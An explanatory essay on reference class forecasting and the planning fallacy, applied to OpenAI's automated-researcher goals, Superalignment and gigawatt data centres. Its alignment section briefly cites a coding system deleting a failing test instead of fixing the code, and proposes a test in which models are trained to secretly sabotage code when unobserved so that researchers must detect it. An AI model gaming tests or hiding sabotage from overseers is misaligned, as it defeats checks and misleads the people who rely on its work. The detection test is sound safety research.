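# Forecasting whether ambitious AGI and alignment projects will succeed, using reference classes

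## Inside and outside views of an ambitious project

Reference class forecasting is a way of predicting how a project will turn out from the results of similar past projects. A forecaster picks a set of comparable projects, finds out how many succeeded, how late they ran and what they cost, and starts from those results. The forecaster then considers whether the new project's own plan justifies an adjustment. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the idea in the 1970s, and governments have used it since 2004, mostly to check the budgets of roads and railways. Forecasters can also apply it to projects that aim to build artificial general intelligence, or to make advanced AI reliably do what people intend, though such projects have few obvious predecessors.

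### The curriculum team

Kahneman came to the idea through a bad forecast of his own, which he recounts in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s, he convinced officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgment and decision making, and put together a team to design it and write the textbook. After meeting every Friday afternoon for about a year, the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons, and its members thought they were doing well. Kahneman asked each of them to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the ministry. The estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

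One member, Seymour Fox, was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert on curricula. Kahneman asked him to recall other teams that had built a curriculum from scratch, and how much longer they had needed from the stage this team had reached. Fox answered that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he could recall none of the rest taking less than seven years or more than ten. He thought the present team was slightly below average compared with the others.

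Fox had known all of this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was well within the group's range, but he had never connected the two. Telling the team changed nothing. In an earlier version of the story, which the LessWrong post *Kahneman's planning anecdote* quotes at length, the forecast was "quietly dropped from active debate" and the team carried on. They finished the book eight years later. By then Kahneman had long since left the team and the country, the ministry had lost its enthusiasm, and no school ever used the textbook.

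The team's two-year guess was an inside view, a forecast built from the project's own plan, steps and mechanisms, such as the number of chapters to write and the months each would take. Fox's second answer was an outside view, a forecast built from the outcomes of comparable cases. The teams he recalled were the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as comparable. The 40% was a base rate, which is how often an outcome (here, giving up) occurred in that class.

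The two views differed on how many years the project would take. The inside view also included no estimate of the chance of failure, because nobody on the team had considered that they might not finish.

Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's numbers "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the method. Fox was working from memory, and nobody checked his tally. Kahneman concludes only that a well-chosen class gives a forecaster a rough range, and that the two-year estimate fell outside it.

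### Why plans come out too rosy

Project forecasts can be wrong partly because planners consider possible mishaps one at a time and reasonably dismiss each as unlikely. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, give the example of a building that will open on time only if there are no late deliveries, strikes or bad weather. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be large. If twenty independent mishaps could each delay a project, and each has a 5% chance of happening, the chance that none happens is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

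Projects also run into many problems that nobody anticipated. The curriculum team lost time to divorces, illnesses and bureaucracy. It had also extrapolated from its first chapters, which were easier than the later ones and written when its commitment was probably at its peak. An outside view doesn't require anyone to foresee such problems, because the earlier teams' completion times already reflect whatever went wrong for them.

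Kahneman and Tversky named the resulting error the planning fallacy. People underestimate how long their tasks will take, even when they have often run late before. Wishful thinking explains some cases, but Kahneman and Tversky noted that the error often occurs even where planners are penalized for guessing low. They thought it arose mainly because planners neglect the record of similar cases. Later writers extended the term to cover underestimated costs and risks and overestimated benefits.

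The evidence for the planning fallacy is good, though not uniform. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes a well-known experiment in which psychology students gave "realistic" predictions of when they would finish their honours theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than predicted, and 70% ran over. *Planning for the planning fallacy* (Grushka-Cockayne, Read and De Reyck, 2012) examined about 4,000 British and American projects from two sources. Practically every project in one dataset went over budget, but the other showed little or no planning fallacy in either cost or duration. The paper concluded that the error is not universal and that cognitive bias cannot be its only cause.

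The other main candidate is strategic misrepresentation, the deliberate distortion of a forecast to get something, usually approval or money. Flyvbjerg (2021), in *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management*, cites a consultant who asked an engineer why his profession's cost estimates always came out too low. The engineer replied that "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built". According to Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, the premier of New South Wales kept the first budget for the Sydney Opera House low so that construction could begin before an election.

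Anecdotes like these show that people sometimes slant forecasts deliberately, and a comparison between railways and roads suggests where this is more likely. In the countries that Flyvbjerg and his co-authors discuss, rail projects typically compete for discretionary grants, so a city that submits an honest forecast may lose to one that doesn't. Road money tends to arrive in blocks, with less competition between projects. A study of why traffic forecasts for 234 rail and road projects had missed found that "deliberately slanted forecasts" were a main stated cause for 25% of the rail projects and none of the road projects. The 25% could well be too low, because people may be reluctant to admit to slanting a forecast. Rail and road also differ in other ways. For example, road projects are more common, which gives road forecasters more chances to learn.

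Kahneman and Bent Flyvbjerg, an economic geographer who studies very large projects, argued over the two explanations in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2003. They kept arguing in private, and Kahneman interviewed officials who plan infrastructure around New York. They concluded that both explanations apply. Where little is at stake, as in a laboratory, honest optimism is the main cause. As the money and political pressure grow, deliberate shading of forecasts adds to the optimism and accounts for a larger share.

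The two causes also combine through selection. If sponsors fund the proposals that look best on paper, they will tend to pick the ones whose planners underestimated the most, whether by mistake or on purpose. Flyvbjerg calls this "survival of the unfittest". Even if the average planner were unbiased, the average approved plan would still be too optimistic.

The distinction matters less to an outside forecaster than to the sponsor. The forecaster usually can't tell whether a company's announced date is a sincere expectation, a way to motivate staff or a pitch to investors, and the record of past projects mixes all three. A correction based on that record works as long as the new date is about as optimistic as the old ones were. This can stop being true when people anticipate the correction. Grushka-Cockayne and her co-authors point out that a contractor who expects a 25% uplift on every estimate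 has a reason to submit estimates that are 20% too low.

### The three steps

Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, turned the outside view into a procedure with three steps:

1. Identify a reference class of past, similar projects, broad enough to give meaningful statistics and narrow enough that its members really are comparable with the new one.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class, from credible data on projects that have ended.
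3. Compare the new project with that distribution, to find its most likely outcome.

Most of the arguments are about the first step. The third step uses the statistics to adjust an ordinary forecast, moving the best guess toward the class average and widening the range around it.

Kahneman and Tversky explain the first of these with a publisher who must guess the sales of a new book. The manuscript impresses him and he expects 12,000 copies. Books of that kind sell 4,000 on average. How far he should trust his impression depends on how good such impressions have been, which the correlation between past predictions and actual sales measures: 0 if his hunches are worthless, 1 if they are perfect. Suppose he thinks that, shown two manuscripts, he could pick the better seller 80% of the time. Kahneman and Tversky convert this into a rough correlation of 0.6 (twice 0.8, minus 1). The corrected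 forecast starts at the class average and goes 0.6 of the way toward the hunch:

4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies.

With a correlation of 0 the answer would be 4,000, however much he loved the book.

The widening deals with a separate error, overconfidence. When people give a range that they are 98% sure contains the true value, the truth should fall outside it about 2% of the time. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, it typically did so more than 25% of the time. They recommend starting from the spread of outcomes in the class and narrowing it only as much as the forecaster's skill justifies. If *c* is the width of the range for the class and *r* is the correlation, the range for the single case has width *c* × √(1 − *r*²). A correlation of 0.4 narrows the range by only 8%, which many of their students found hard to believe.

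The formula assumes roughly normal, bell-shaped outcomes, but the outcomes of large projects often have a fat tail, meaning that extreme results are far more common than a bell curve implies. In those cases, it is safer to take the range directly from the actual results in the reference class. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had yet tested their procedure systematically.

When the question is whether a project will succeed at all, the base rate of success replaces the class average. A forecaster advising the curriculum team would have started from a 60% chance of finishing and lowered it slightly because Fox rated the team below average. The quality of the syllabus and the good mood on Friday afternoons would have mattered only to the extent that they had distinguished the earlier teams that finished from those that didn't.

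### Projects without precedents

The natural objection to reference classes is that some projects have no past cases to compare them with. Flyvbjerg thinks project managers make this objection far too often, and he calls the habit uniqueness bias. His best counterexample is the Apollo programme. NASA's engineers first estimated that landing people on the moon would cost $10 billion, then raised the figure to $13 billion after their superiors objected that it assumed everything would work. NASA's leaders increased it to $20 billion, got Congress to approve it and delivered on budget. They disliked hearing Apollo described as exceptional, and held that the basic knowledge and technology already existed.

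That last claim may not carry over. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that some forecasts have little or no past record to draw on, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia, which depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made. Their partial solution was to compare a different quantity. The costs of two quite different inventions are hard to compare, but the percentages by which they exceeded their budgets may be comparable, because those depend on how realistically people plan. Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants have no fleet of such plants to compare with, so they use other kinds of projects. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), programmes such as Britain's STEP build mixed reference classes from fission plants, large scientific facilities, space missions and transport works.

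Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work. Definitions vary, and the differences affect forecasts. The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) defines AGI as "AI that can do most cognitive work as well as humans", a standard a system could meet well before it matched skilled humans at nearly all such work. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's behaviour, goals and values the ones its makers intended. For example, a coding system might delete a failing test instead of fixing the code, which its makers did not intend. Preventing such behaviour is harder in much more capable systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) still lists better methods of alignment and control among the critical research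 needs, so there is no finished alignment success to put in a reference class.

Three cases can make the method concrete.

OpenAI has publicly set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Nobody had built one when the company announced the goal.

In 2023 OpenAI launched Superalignment, a research programme that aimed to solve, within four years, the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised the programme a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then.

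A gigawatt data centre is a building complex full of AI chips that draws about as much electricity as a large nuclear reactor produces. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), AI developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres, betting that computing power will continue to matter.

The data centre is the easiest of the three to place in a reference class, because people have long been putting up large, power-hungry buildings and recording how the projects went. The two OpenAI projects depend on research results that may not arrive, and it isn't obvious what finishing Superalignment would look like. The question is how well a forecaster can use the outcomes of past projects to estimate each project's chance of success, delay and cost overrun.

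## Deciding what counts as success, delay and overrun

Kahneman's curriculum team finished its textbook, but the book was late and no school used it, so whether the team succeeded depends on which of these outcomes the question is about.

A forecaster has to write down the exact event before counting past cases, and then use the same definition for those cases and the new project. If 100 companies announced a technical goal, 60 later declared it met, and outsiders could confirm 30 of those, the base rate would be 60% for declared success and 30% for confirmed success. Using the declared rate to predict confirmed success would overestimate the chance by a factor of two.

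Writing the event down first also stops the forecaster from picking a definition that suits the answer they want. Someone who hopes a project will work can usually find a reason to count a borderline case as a success. Vague wording causes trouble even when nobody has a stake in the result. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that runs forecasting contests, wondered whether a song counts as AI-created if people wrote it and an AI only sang it, and gave estimates from about 80% to 5%, "depending on the judging criteria".

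### Six outcomes

"Success or failure" is too coarse for most projects. Suppose a company promises a one-gigawatt data centre by the end of 2028 for $10 billion. The project could end in at least six ways:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Reached | The site runs at full power in November 2028 and cost $10 billion. |
| Reached late | It runs at full power in 2030. |
| Reached over budget | It runs at full power on time and cost $15 billion. |
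| Reached but useless | It runs on time and on budget, but nobody wants the computing power. |
| Redefined | In 2027 the company changes the target to 600 megawatts, and meets that. |
| Abandoned | The company sells the half-built site. |

A project can be both late and over budget, so it is better to record the date and the cost as numbers than to put the project in a single category. Schedule overrun is the actual duration divided by the estimated duration, minus one. The curriculum team took eight years instead of about two, so its overrun was 8 / 2 − 1, or about 300%. The estimate has to be the one that stood when the sponsor decided to proceed, because a company that issues a new schedule every year and measures itself against the latest can appear on time however long the project takes.

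Redefinition is the hardest outcome to spot, because the project usually keeps its name. Even when there are good reasons to change a goal, the forecast was about the goal as originally worded, so the forecaster should record whether the project met that goal and note the new one separately.

### The project and its field

A forecast about one project is also different from a forecast about its field, so a forecaster can't assume that a probability for the field applies to a company. AGI may arrive even if a particular lab fails to build it. If five labs each had a 20% chance of building it by some date, and their outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If the same obstacle would stop all five, the chance could be as low as 20%.

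The same goes for automated AI research. In October 2026 the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report by the end of 2027 that it had crossed one of its own thresholds for automating or accelerating machine-learning research. Such a report would not show whether OpenAI had met its goal.

With alignment the gap tends to run the other way, since a programme may hire its staff, publish its methods and meet every milestone while alignment stays unsolved. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reported that in September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. By then several labs had been running alignment teams for years, and many of those teams had presumably done what their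 managers asked.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI says it has already met one dated goal (a public target with a deadline). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and Pachocki held a livestream on 28 October 2025. Altman called it "plausible" that the company would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes his recap on X: "We may totally fail at this goal".

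Those hedges matter for scoring, because someone who calls an outcome plausible and adds that he may totally fail hasn't claimed that it is more likely than not. If OpenAI had missed the date, that alone wouldn't have shown that Altman's judgment was bad. The Information, however, described the same dates as Pachocki's "very specific prediction".

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that "according to our measurements" it had reached the intern goal. It defined a research intern as a system that does "well-defined research tasks under human direction", and said that some of these tasks would take an experienced person several days.

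The most quoted evidence was that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent here is an AI system that carries out multi-step work on a computer, mostly coding, and an agent-workday is eight hours of one agent running. Kahn's article opens by misreading the figure as more than three days of "research output" per human day. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, converts it to 24.8 agent-hours for every eight human hours, with many agents running at once, and points out that it doesn't establish any gain in productivity. An agent that spent eight hours stuck on a bug would add a full workday to the total.

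The success rates are closer to what the definition describes. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks that researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would have needed. Success generally rose between January and July, though the company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention, which the definition allows, since an intern works "under human direction". But the tasks in this group would take a person a day at most, and the definition covers tasks of a few days.

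OpenAI published newer figures in November. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without intervention in October, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. OpenAI had changed its method and warned that researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise doesn't reliably measure improvement in the agents.

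Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, measured its own progress and judged the result. Nobody outside the company can check the work. Gear Live would rather track whether better models arrive faster than they used to.

In OpenAI's defence, the date was public for more than ten months, and the company didn't move it. Part of the definition was public too. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reported in March that the intern would handle tasks that take a person a few days. OpenAI also published its methods and some unflattering numbers, including the one about interventions, and wrote that the overall pace of research probably wouldn't keep up with its usage figures.

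This defence answers the charge that OpenAI moved the deadline. It is weaker as a defence of the definition, because Heaven's article described an "autonomous" intern and the September definition describes one working under human direction. Outsiders can use the published data to dispute OpenAI's interpretation, but not to recount the successes.

How much this matters depends on the wording that a forecaster would have chosen in October 2025:

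| Wording of the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Will OpenAI announce by the end of September 2026 that it has an automated research intern? | Yes |
| Will a senior OpenAI researcher prefer a model to a human intern for most tasks? | Yes. Noam Brown told The Information so about GPT-5.6. |
| Will OpenAI's own measurements show a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction? | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
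| Will OpenAI's announcement meet a milestone that calls for an "autonomous" system? | Unclear. FutureSearch put it at 43%. |
| Will agents finish most four-to-eight-hour research tasks without intervention? | No. The figure was 35% in October, according to EconoTimes. |
| Will outside evaluators with access to the system confirm the result? | No |

A forecaster who gave 90% in October 2025 would look excellent on the top row and poor on the bottom one.

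### The wording of the March 2028 goal

The goal for March 2028 has changed more than the intern goal did. In the October 2025 livestream, Pachocki described the future researcher as "a system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects" (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). Altman wanted to build a "true automated AI researcher" and "define what that means" instead of looking for a definition of AGI that would satisfy everyone (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*).

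In June 2026, *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said that by March 2028 "we may have a significant fraction of our research" done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* interpreted this as backing away from full autonomy. That seems a fair reading of the sentence, but *Built for broad benefit* still lists building an automated AI researcher as a main goal. Three months later, OpenAI was aiming for an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision", and Kahn described it as able to set its own research questions.

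These versions set very different standards. With agents running for three times as many hours as people work, OpenAI could argue that it met the June version in the summer of 2026, but not that it had a system that carries out large projects on its own. If OpenAI declares success in 2028 on the June wording alone, a forecaster who started from the October 2025 goal should record the goal as redefined.

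### Criteria for the automated researcher

Resolution criteria are rules, written in advance, that decide whether a forecast event has happened. The following set stays close to Pachocki's original description but permits the supervision that OpenAI now plans:

1. By 31 March 2028 OpenAI has a system that can complete AI research projects that would each take a skilled researcher at least a month.
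2. Outside judges choose ten such projects with unpublished answers and give the system a one-page brief for each. It passes if at least six of its ten reports are as good as a competent researcher's. The judges grade them mixed in with human reports, without knowing which are which.
3. People may approve spending, grant access to computers and stop the system for safety. If anyone corrects its approach or suggests an idea, that project counts as a fail.
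4. The judges are three AI researchers with no financial stake in OpenAI or its competitors.
5. OpenAI sets aside a fixed version of the system by the deadline, and the judges have six more months to test it.
6. If OpenAI refuses the test, the judges decide from public evidence. If that isn't enough to show success, the answer is no.

Some of these numbers are judgment calls. A month is a guess at what "larger" means, given that an intern handles work that takes a few days. The third rule is needed because "supervision" could mean anything from approving a budget to stepping in every day to fix problems.

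The fifth rule includes an extra six months to prevent a common kind of dispute. Traders in the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* disagreed about whether an AI had to win gold by the end of 2025 or only be capable of it by then, and whether testing a newer model on an older competition would count. They also had to defer to the two people whose bet the market was about.

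The sixth rule departs from a common practice. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026* resolves as ambiguous if nobody publishes a result that year. That works for a benchmark score but would be a mistake for a company's goal, because a company that has missed its target has a reason to publish nothing. Its failure would then drop out of the record, and the base rate of success would look too high.

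Judges may also struggle to find suitable tests. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR has also piloted an experiment that could help, and its random assignment is worth copying. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent up to eight hours making a training script run faster, each with one of two Anthropic models assigned at random. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But the experiment measures how much a model helps a person, so a large speed-up wouldn't show that the model could do the project alone.

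If the system passes four projects out of ten, the answer is no, but the forecaster should record the four, because a near miss and a total failure are very different evidence about the next deadline. It also makes sense to keep the question open for a few years after March 2028, to measure the delay if the system succeeds late. The original schedule ran for 29 months from the livestream, so a success in March 2029 would take 41 months, an overrun of 41 / 29 − 1, or 41%.

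Stricter criteria can lower the probability but never raise it. For example, the judges could also require the system to choose its own questions, as in Kahn's description. Any system that met this requirement would also pass the version above, but some systems would pass only the easier version. The most lenient criterion is whether OpenAI announces success by the deadline. Forecasting that is also reasonable, as long as nobody mistakes it for a forecast of what the system can do.

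### When a developer pauses on purpose

OpenAI might miss the date because it chose to stop, as it did with some of its training in the summer of 2026. The simplest rule is to count the time stopped as part of the project's duration. Past projects stopped for strikes, lawsuits and funding gaps, and their recorded durations include that time. Subtracting stoppages only from the new project would make the comparison unfair.

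The forecaster should still record how long the pause lasted and why it happened. If OpenAI paused for six months and reached the goal in September 2028, the overrun would be 21% counting the pause and zero excluding it. Only a pause the company announced at the time should be recorded this way, because otherwise any slow stretch could be called a pause in hindsight. Recording a miss doesn't imply that the pause was a bad decision.

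### Criteria for an alignment programme

Superalignment's four-year goal needs two separate questions, one about the programme and one about the field.

A concrete test can define success for the programme. By the end of the fourth year, the programme must publish a method for detecting bad behaviour that a model hides. An outside team then takes twenty copies of the strongest model it can get and trains ten of them to have a secret bad habit, such as sabotaging code when nobody seems to be checking. The programme's researchers, who don't know how many copies have the habit, must classify at least 18 of the 20 correctly. Someone flipping a coin for each copy would manage that about once in 5,000 tries. The researchers must also remove the habit from at least eight of the ten without making the models noticeably worse at other work. If they can find the habits but not remove them, the forecaster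 counts this as a partial success and records both scores.

The question about the field is whether developers can get AI systems much smarter than people to reliably pursue intended goals. Until such systems exist to test, the answer is "not shown", however well the programme did. The habits planted by an outside team are also a limited stand-in for habits that arise by accident, which may be harder to find.

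An independent panel, not appointed by the company alone, should judge both questions. The record should also show whether the company delivered the staff and computing power it promised, but as an explanation of the result and not as part of it. If the company closes the team and nobody takes over the same goal and deadline, the programme counts as abandoned, even if the team's members carry on elsewhere.

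If a company stops training more capable models so that safety research can catch up, the alignment programme continues. An alignment method that arrives two years late may still arrive in time if dangerous systems are also two years late. The forecaster should therefore record both the date of success and the capabilities of the best models at that point.

### Criteria for a data centre

Success is easier to judge for the data centre, because it is largely a matter of reading a meter. The project succeeds on the first day that the site draws an average of at least 900 megawatts over 24 hours, counting both grid power and its own generators. The threshold is a little under a gigawatt because computers rarely all run at full power at once. Whoever holds the electricity records judges whether the site has met it. If the owner keeps those records private, satellite images and planning documents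 are the fallback. A lenient version would count the day the first building opens, which might come a year or more earlier.

Cost overrun is the final cost divided by the budget at the decision to proceed, minus one, with both in constant prices. Suppose the budget was $10 billion, the final bill was $15 billion, and prices rose 10% in between. The bill in the original prices is 15 / 1.1, or $13.6 billion, so the overrun is 36% instead of 50%. The budget for the buildings and power supply should be separate from the budget for chips, because an owner may switch to newer chips halfway through and spend far more for reasons unrelated to construction.

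Sites that open in phases are often only partly completed, so the forecaster should record the date and capacity of each phase. These records also show whether the owner has reduced the project's scope. If the owner cuts the plan to 600 megawatts but still spends the budgeted $10 billion in constant prices, the cost per megawatt rises from the planned $10 million to $16.7 million, a 67% overrun that the total cost doesn't show.

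## Choosing a defensible reference class

After writing down what would count as success, a forecaster chooses which past projects to compare against. The gigawatt data centre is a large building, a computing project and an electricity project, and it may be its owner's first attempt at anything so big. Each description puts it in a different group of past projects, and those groups have different rates of delay.

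In 1876, the logician John Venn raised what philosophers call the reference class problem. He imagined John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and asked how likely Smith was to reach sixty-one. Fifty-year-old Englishmen and tuberculosis patients have different survival rates, and Smith belongs to both groups.

The puzzle is most awkward for frequentists, who define a probability as how often an outcome occurs in a class of cases. If Smith belongs to many classes, he has many probabilities of reaching sixty-one, and the definition gives no way to choose among them. Using the narrowest possible class doesn't help, because it contains only Smith, and nobody knows yet whether he will reach sixty-one. Hans Reichenbach, the philosopher who named the problem, recommended the narrowest class with reliable statistics. That is sensible advice, but two classes can both qualify. There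 may be good figures for Englishmen of fifty and for tuberculosis patients, but none for people who are both.

Hájek (2007) argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that the problem isn't limited to frequentists. Someone who treats probabilities as degrees of belief can avoid it only by not saying which beliefs the evidence supports, and then the theory gives no guidance. He splits the problem in two. The first part is what the probability of an event really is, and he thinks this question goes away if every probability is conditional. The chance of delay given that a project is a data centre and the chance of delay given that it is its owner's first project are both valid, and they don't contradict each other. The second part is which of these probabilities to use when deciding whether to lend the owner money, and Hájek concedes that this part remains.

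In *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, Roth and Tolbert (2025) argue that statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once, but can't solve it for an individual case. For example, a bank with a million borrowers can check its forecasts by age, by income and by both together, and correct the ones that come out wrong. Nobody can do that with OpenAI's goal for March 2028, which will be met or missed only once.

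### Six tests of a class

No rule picks out the one right class, but a forecaster can reject bad ones by asking six questions:

1. Does the outcome mean the same thing for the past cases as for the new project?
2. Did someone list the cases before anyone knew how they would turn out?
3. Does the list include the failures?
4. Are there enough cases?
5. Did the past projects fail for reasons that could also stop the new one?
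6. Has the rate stayed about the same over time?

When people list past projects after the outcomes are known, they tend to leave out failures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues note that the similar projects people recall most easily are typically the successful ones. Suppose researchers have made 40 attempts at some kind of goal and 10 succeeded. A forecaster who remembers all 10 successes but only three of the failures will estimate a success rate of 10/13, or 77%, when the true rate is 25%.

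The bias toward successful projects is hard to avoid even for someone who knows about it. In 2021 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published Tom Davidson's forecast of AGI. A supplement to it, *Don’t rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists things that science and engineering achieved within decades, including the atomic bomb, most classes of antibiotics and the Moon landing. Davidson says he picked them because they had worked and left out many failed efforts. To allow for this, he divided his cautious estimate by three, which was a guess.

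He also argues that the bias is smaller than it looks, because researchers in a serious field wouldn't spend decades on a non-starter. Fusion power is a difficult case for that argument, since physicists have worked on it since the 1950s and no fusion plant sells electricity yet. Some of the items on his list also weren't goals at his starting date. He counts from the first general-purpose digital computer in 1945 to three billion internet users in 2015, and nobody in 1945 was trying to build the internet. A better list would start from a document written at the time, such as a research agency's funding plan, and follow up every item on it, including the forgotten ones.

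*Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, suggests starting with at least 20 to 30 cases. A sample of that size still leaves a lot of uncertainty. If 40% of 25 independent projects succeeded, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 25), or about 19 percentage points either way. If none of the 25 succeeded, the true success rate could still be 11%, because a rate of 11% would produce 25 failures in a row about one time in twenty.

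How similar the causes of failure need to be depends partly on why projects overrun, which is disputed. Locatelli (2018), in *Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?*, contrasts the views of Flyvbjerg and Peter Love, a construction researcher. Flyvbjerg argues that the details of a megaproject (a project that costs more than about $1 billion) matter much less than its promoters' optimism and politics. If he is right, a forecaster can learn about one kind of project from a quite different kind.

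Love thinks that optimism and deception can't explain overruns on their own, and he puts more weight on each project's scope and content. Locatelli applies this to nuclear plants, which may overrun because their builders haven't standardised designs and supply chains, rather than because they are nuclear. In that case, a plant that copies ten earlier ones belongs in a different class from a new design. Similarly, a company building its twentieth identical data centre hall would belong in a different class from one trying out a new cooling system and its own power station.

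Locatelli also describes a study of 245 large dams built between 1934 and 2007, which is a good example of a stable rate. Budget errors didn't differ significantly by decade, region or type of dam, but they grew with the dam's size. So a forecaster can reasonably pool dams from different decades and continents, but shouldn't use smaller dams to predict the cost of a giant one.

Narrowing a class can also reintroduce sponsors' optimism. "AI projects with excellent researchers and plenty of money" sounds more precise than "AI projects", but sponsors tend to believe that their own project belongs in the narrower class. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) starts by assuming that a project will do no better or worse than its class, and allows adjustments only on strong evidence because they may bring the bias back. Narrowing the class should meet the same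 standard, so a forecaster needs data showing that well-funded teams did better before counting only those teams.

### Nine candidates

The table applies these tests to nine candidate classes. The verdicts are rough, and several depend on which records a forecaster can obtain.

| Class | In its favour | Against it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Hundreds of cases with recorded budgets and dates; similar causes of delay | Cancelled projects may be missing, since they have no final cost | The data centre's buildings and power supply |
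| IT projects | Many cases; requirements often change halfway | Patchy records; "finished" can mean many things | Software around the automated researcher, but not the research |
| First-of-a-kind plants | Builders meet problems that no earlier plant had | Few cases, with very different designs | A data centre with a new kind of power or cooling system |
| State missions | Clear goals, deadlines and a lot of money | A handful of cases; people remember the successes | A rough comparison for the automated researcher |
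| Drug development | Thousands of cases; sponsors often register trials before they have results | Drugs fail for biological reasons | Superalignment, as a guide to how often promising ideas fail later |
| Open mathematical problems | Old lists include the problems that stayed open; a proof settles the matter | The rate is changing now that AI systems also prove conjectures; alignment may not end in a proof | The theoretical parts of Superalignment |
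| Past AI programmes | The closest match in causes of failure | Few cases, vague goals, and far more computing power now than then | Both OpenAI projects |
| Start-ups | Very many cases, including failures | Survival or a profitable sale is a different outcome from a technical goal | Whether a young data-centre company lasts long enough to finish |
| AI trend lines | Frequent, recent measurements of relevant abilities | A trend is not a set of finished cases, so it has no success rate | The automated researcher, as separate evidence |

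The data centre does best on these tests. Locatelli's review of transport projects includes one dataset of 863 roads, and roads, like data centres, depend on permits, contractors and deliveries. One-off projects can have a reference class too. According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the American Planning Association recommends reference class forecasting for "non-routine projects" such as stadiums and museums. A town that builds only one stadium can still compare it with stadiums in other towns.

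Past AI programmes are the most relevant reference class for the automated researcher, but one of the weakest statistically, because few had a deadline and a definition of success that an outsider could check. A forecaster can get more cases by adding other ambitious research programmes, but these match less closely. Drug development is useful for Superalignment mainly because its records are so good. A drug that works in mice and then fails in patients is a little like an alignment method that works on today's models and fails on much more capable ones, though the two may not fail equally often.

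If a measured ability has doubled every few months for several years, extending the trend is a reasonable way to guess where it will be in 2028, but this relies on one case. To build a reference class, a forecaster would have to collect many past technological trends of similar length and count how many continued for another two years.

### Construction and discovery

An AGI project combines work that belongs in different reference classes. Building data centres and power lines and getting chips delivered resembles other megaprojects. Research into how to make a system do something no system has done before mostly doesn't, because builders who run over budget usually still end up with a building, whereas researchers who spend twice their budget may learn only that the idea doesn't work. Adding 50% to a research budget to cover the risk of overrun makes sense only if the research would eventually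 succeed.

Locatelli thinks reference class forecasting doesn't work even for power plants if the new design is radically different from earlier ones, or if there are too few comparable projects, as with the dismantling of old nuclear plants. Aligning AI systems much smarter than people has both problems. For power plants with more familiar designs, Locatelli suggests comparing construction times instead of budgets, because past costs need adjusting for inflation, exchange rates and financing.

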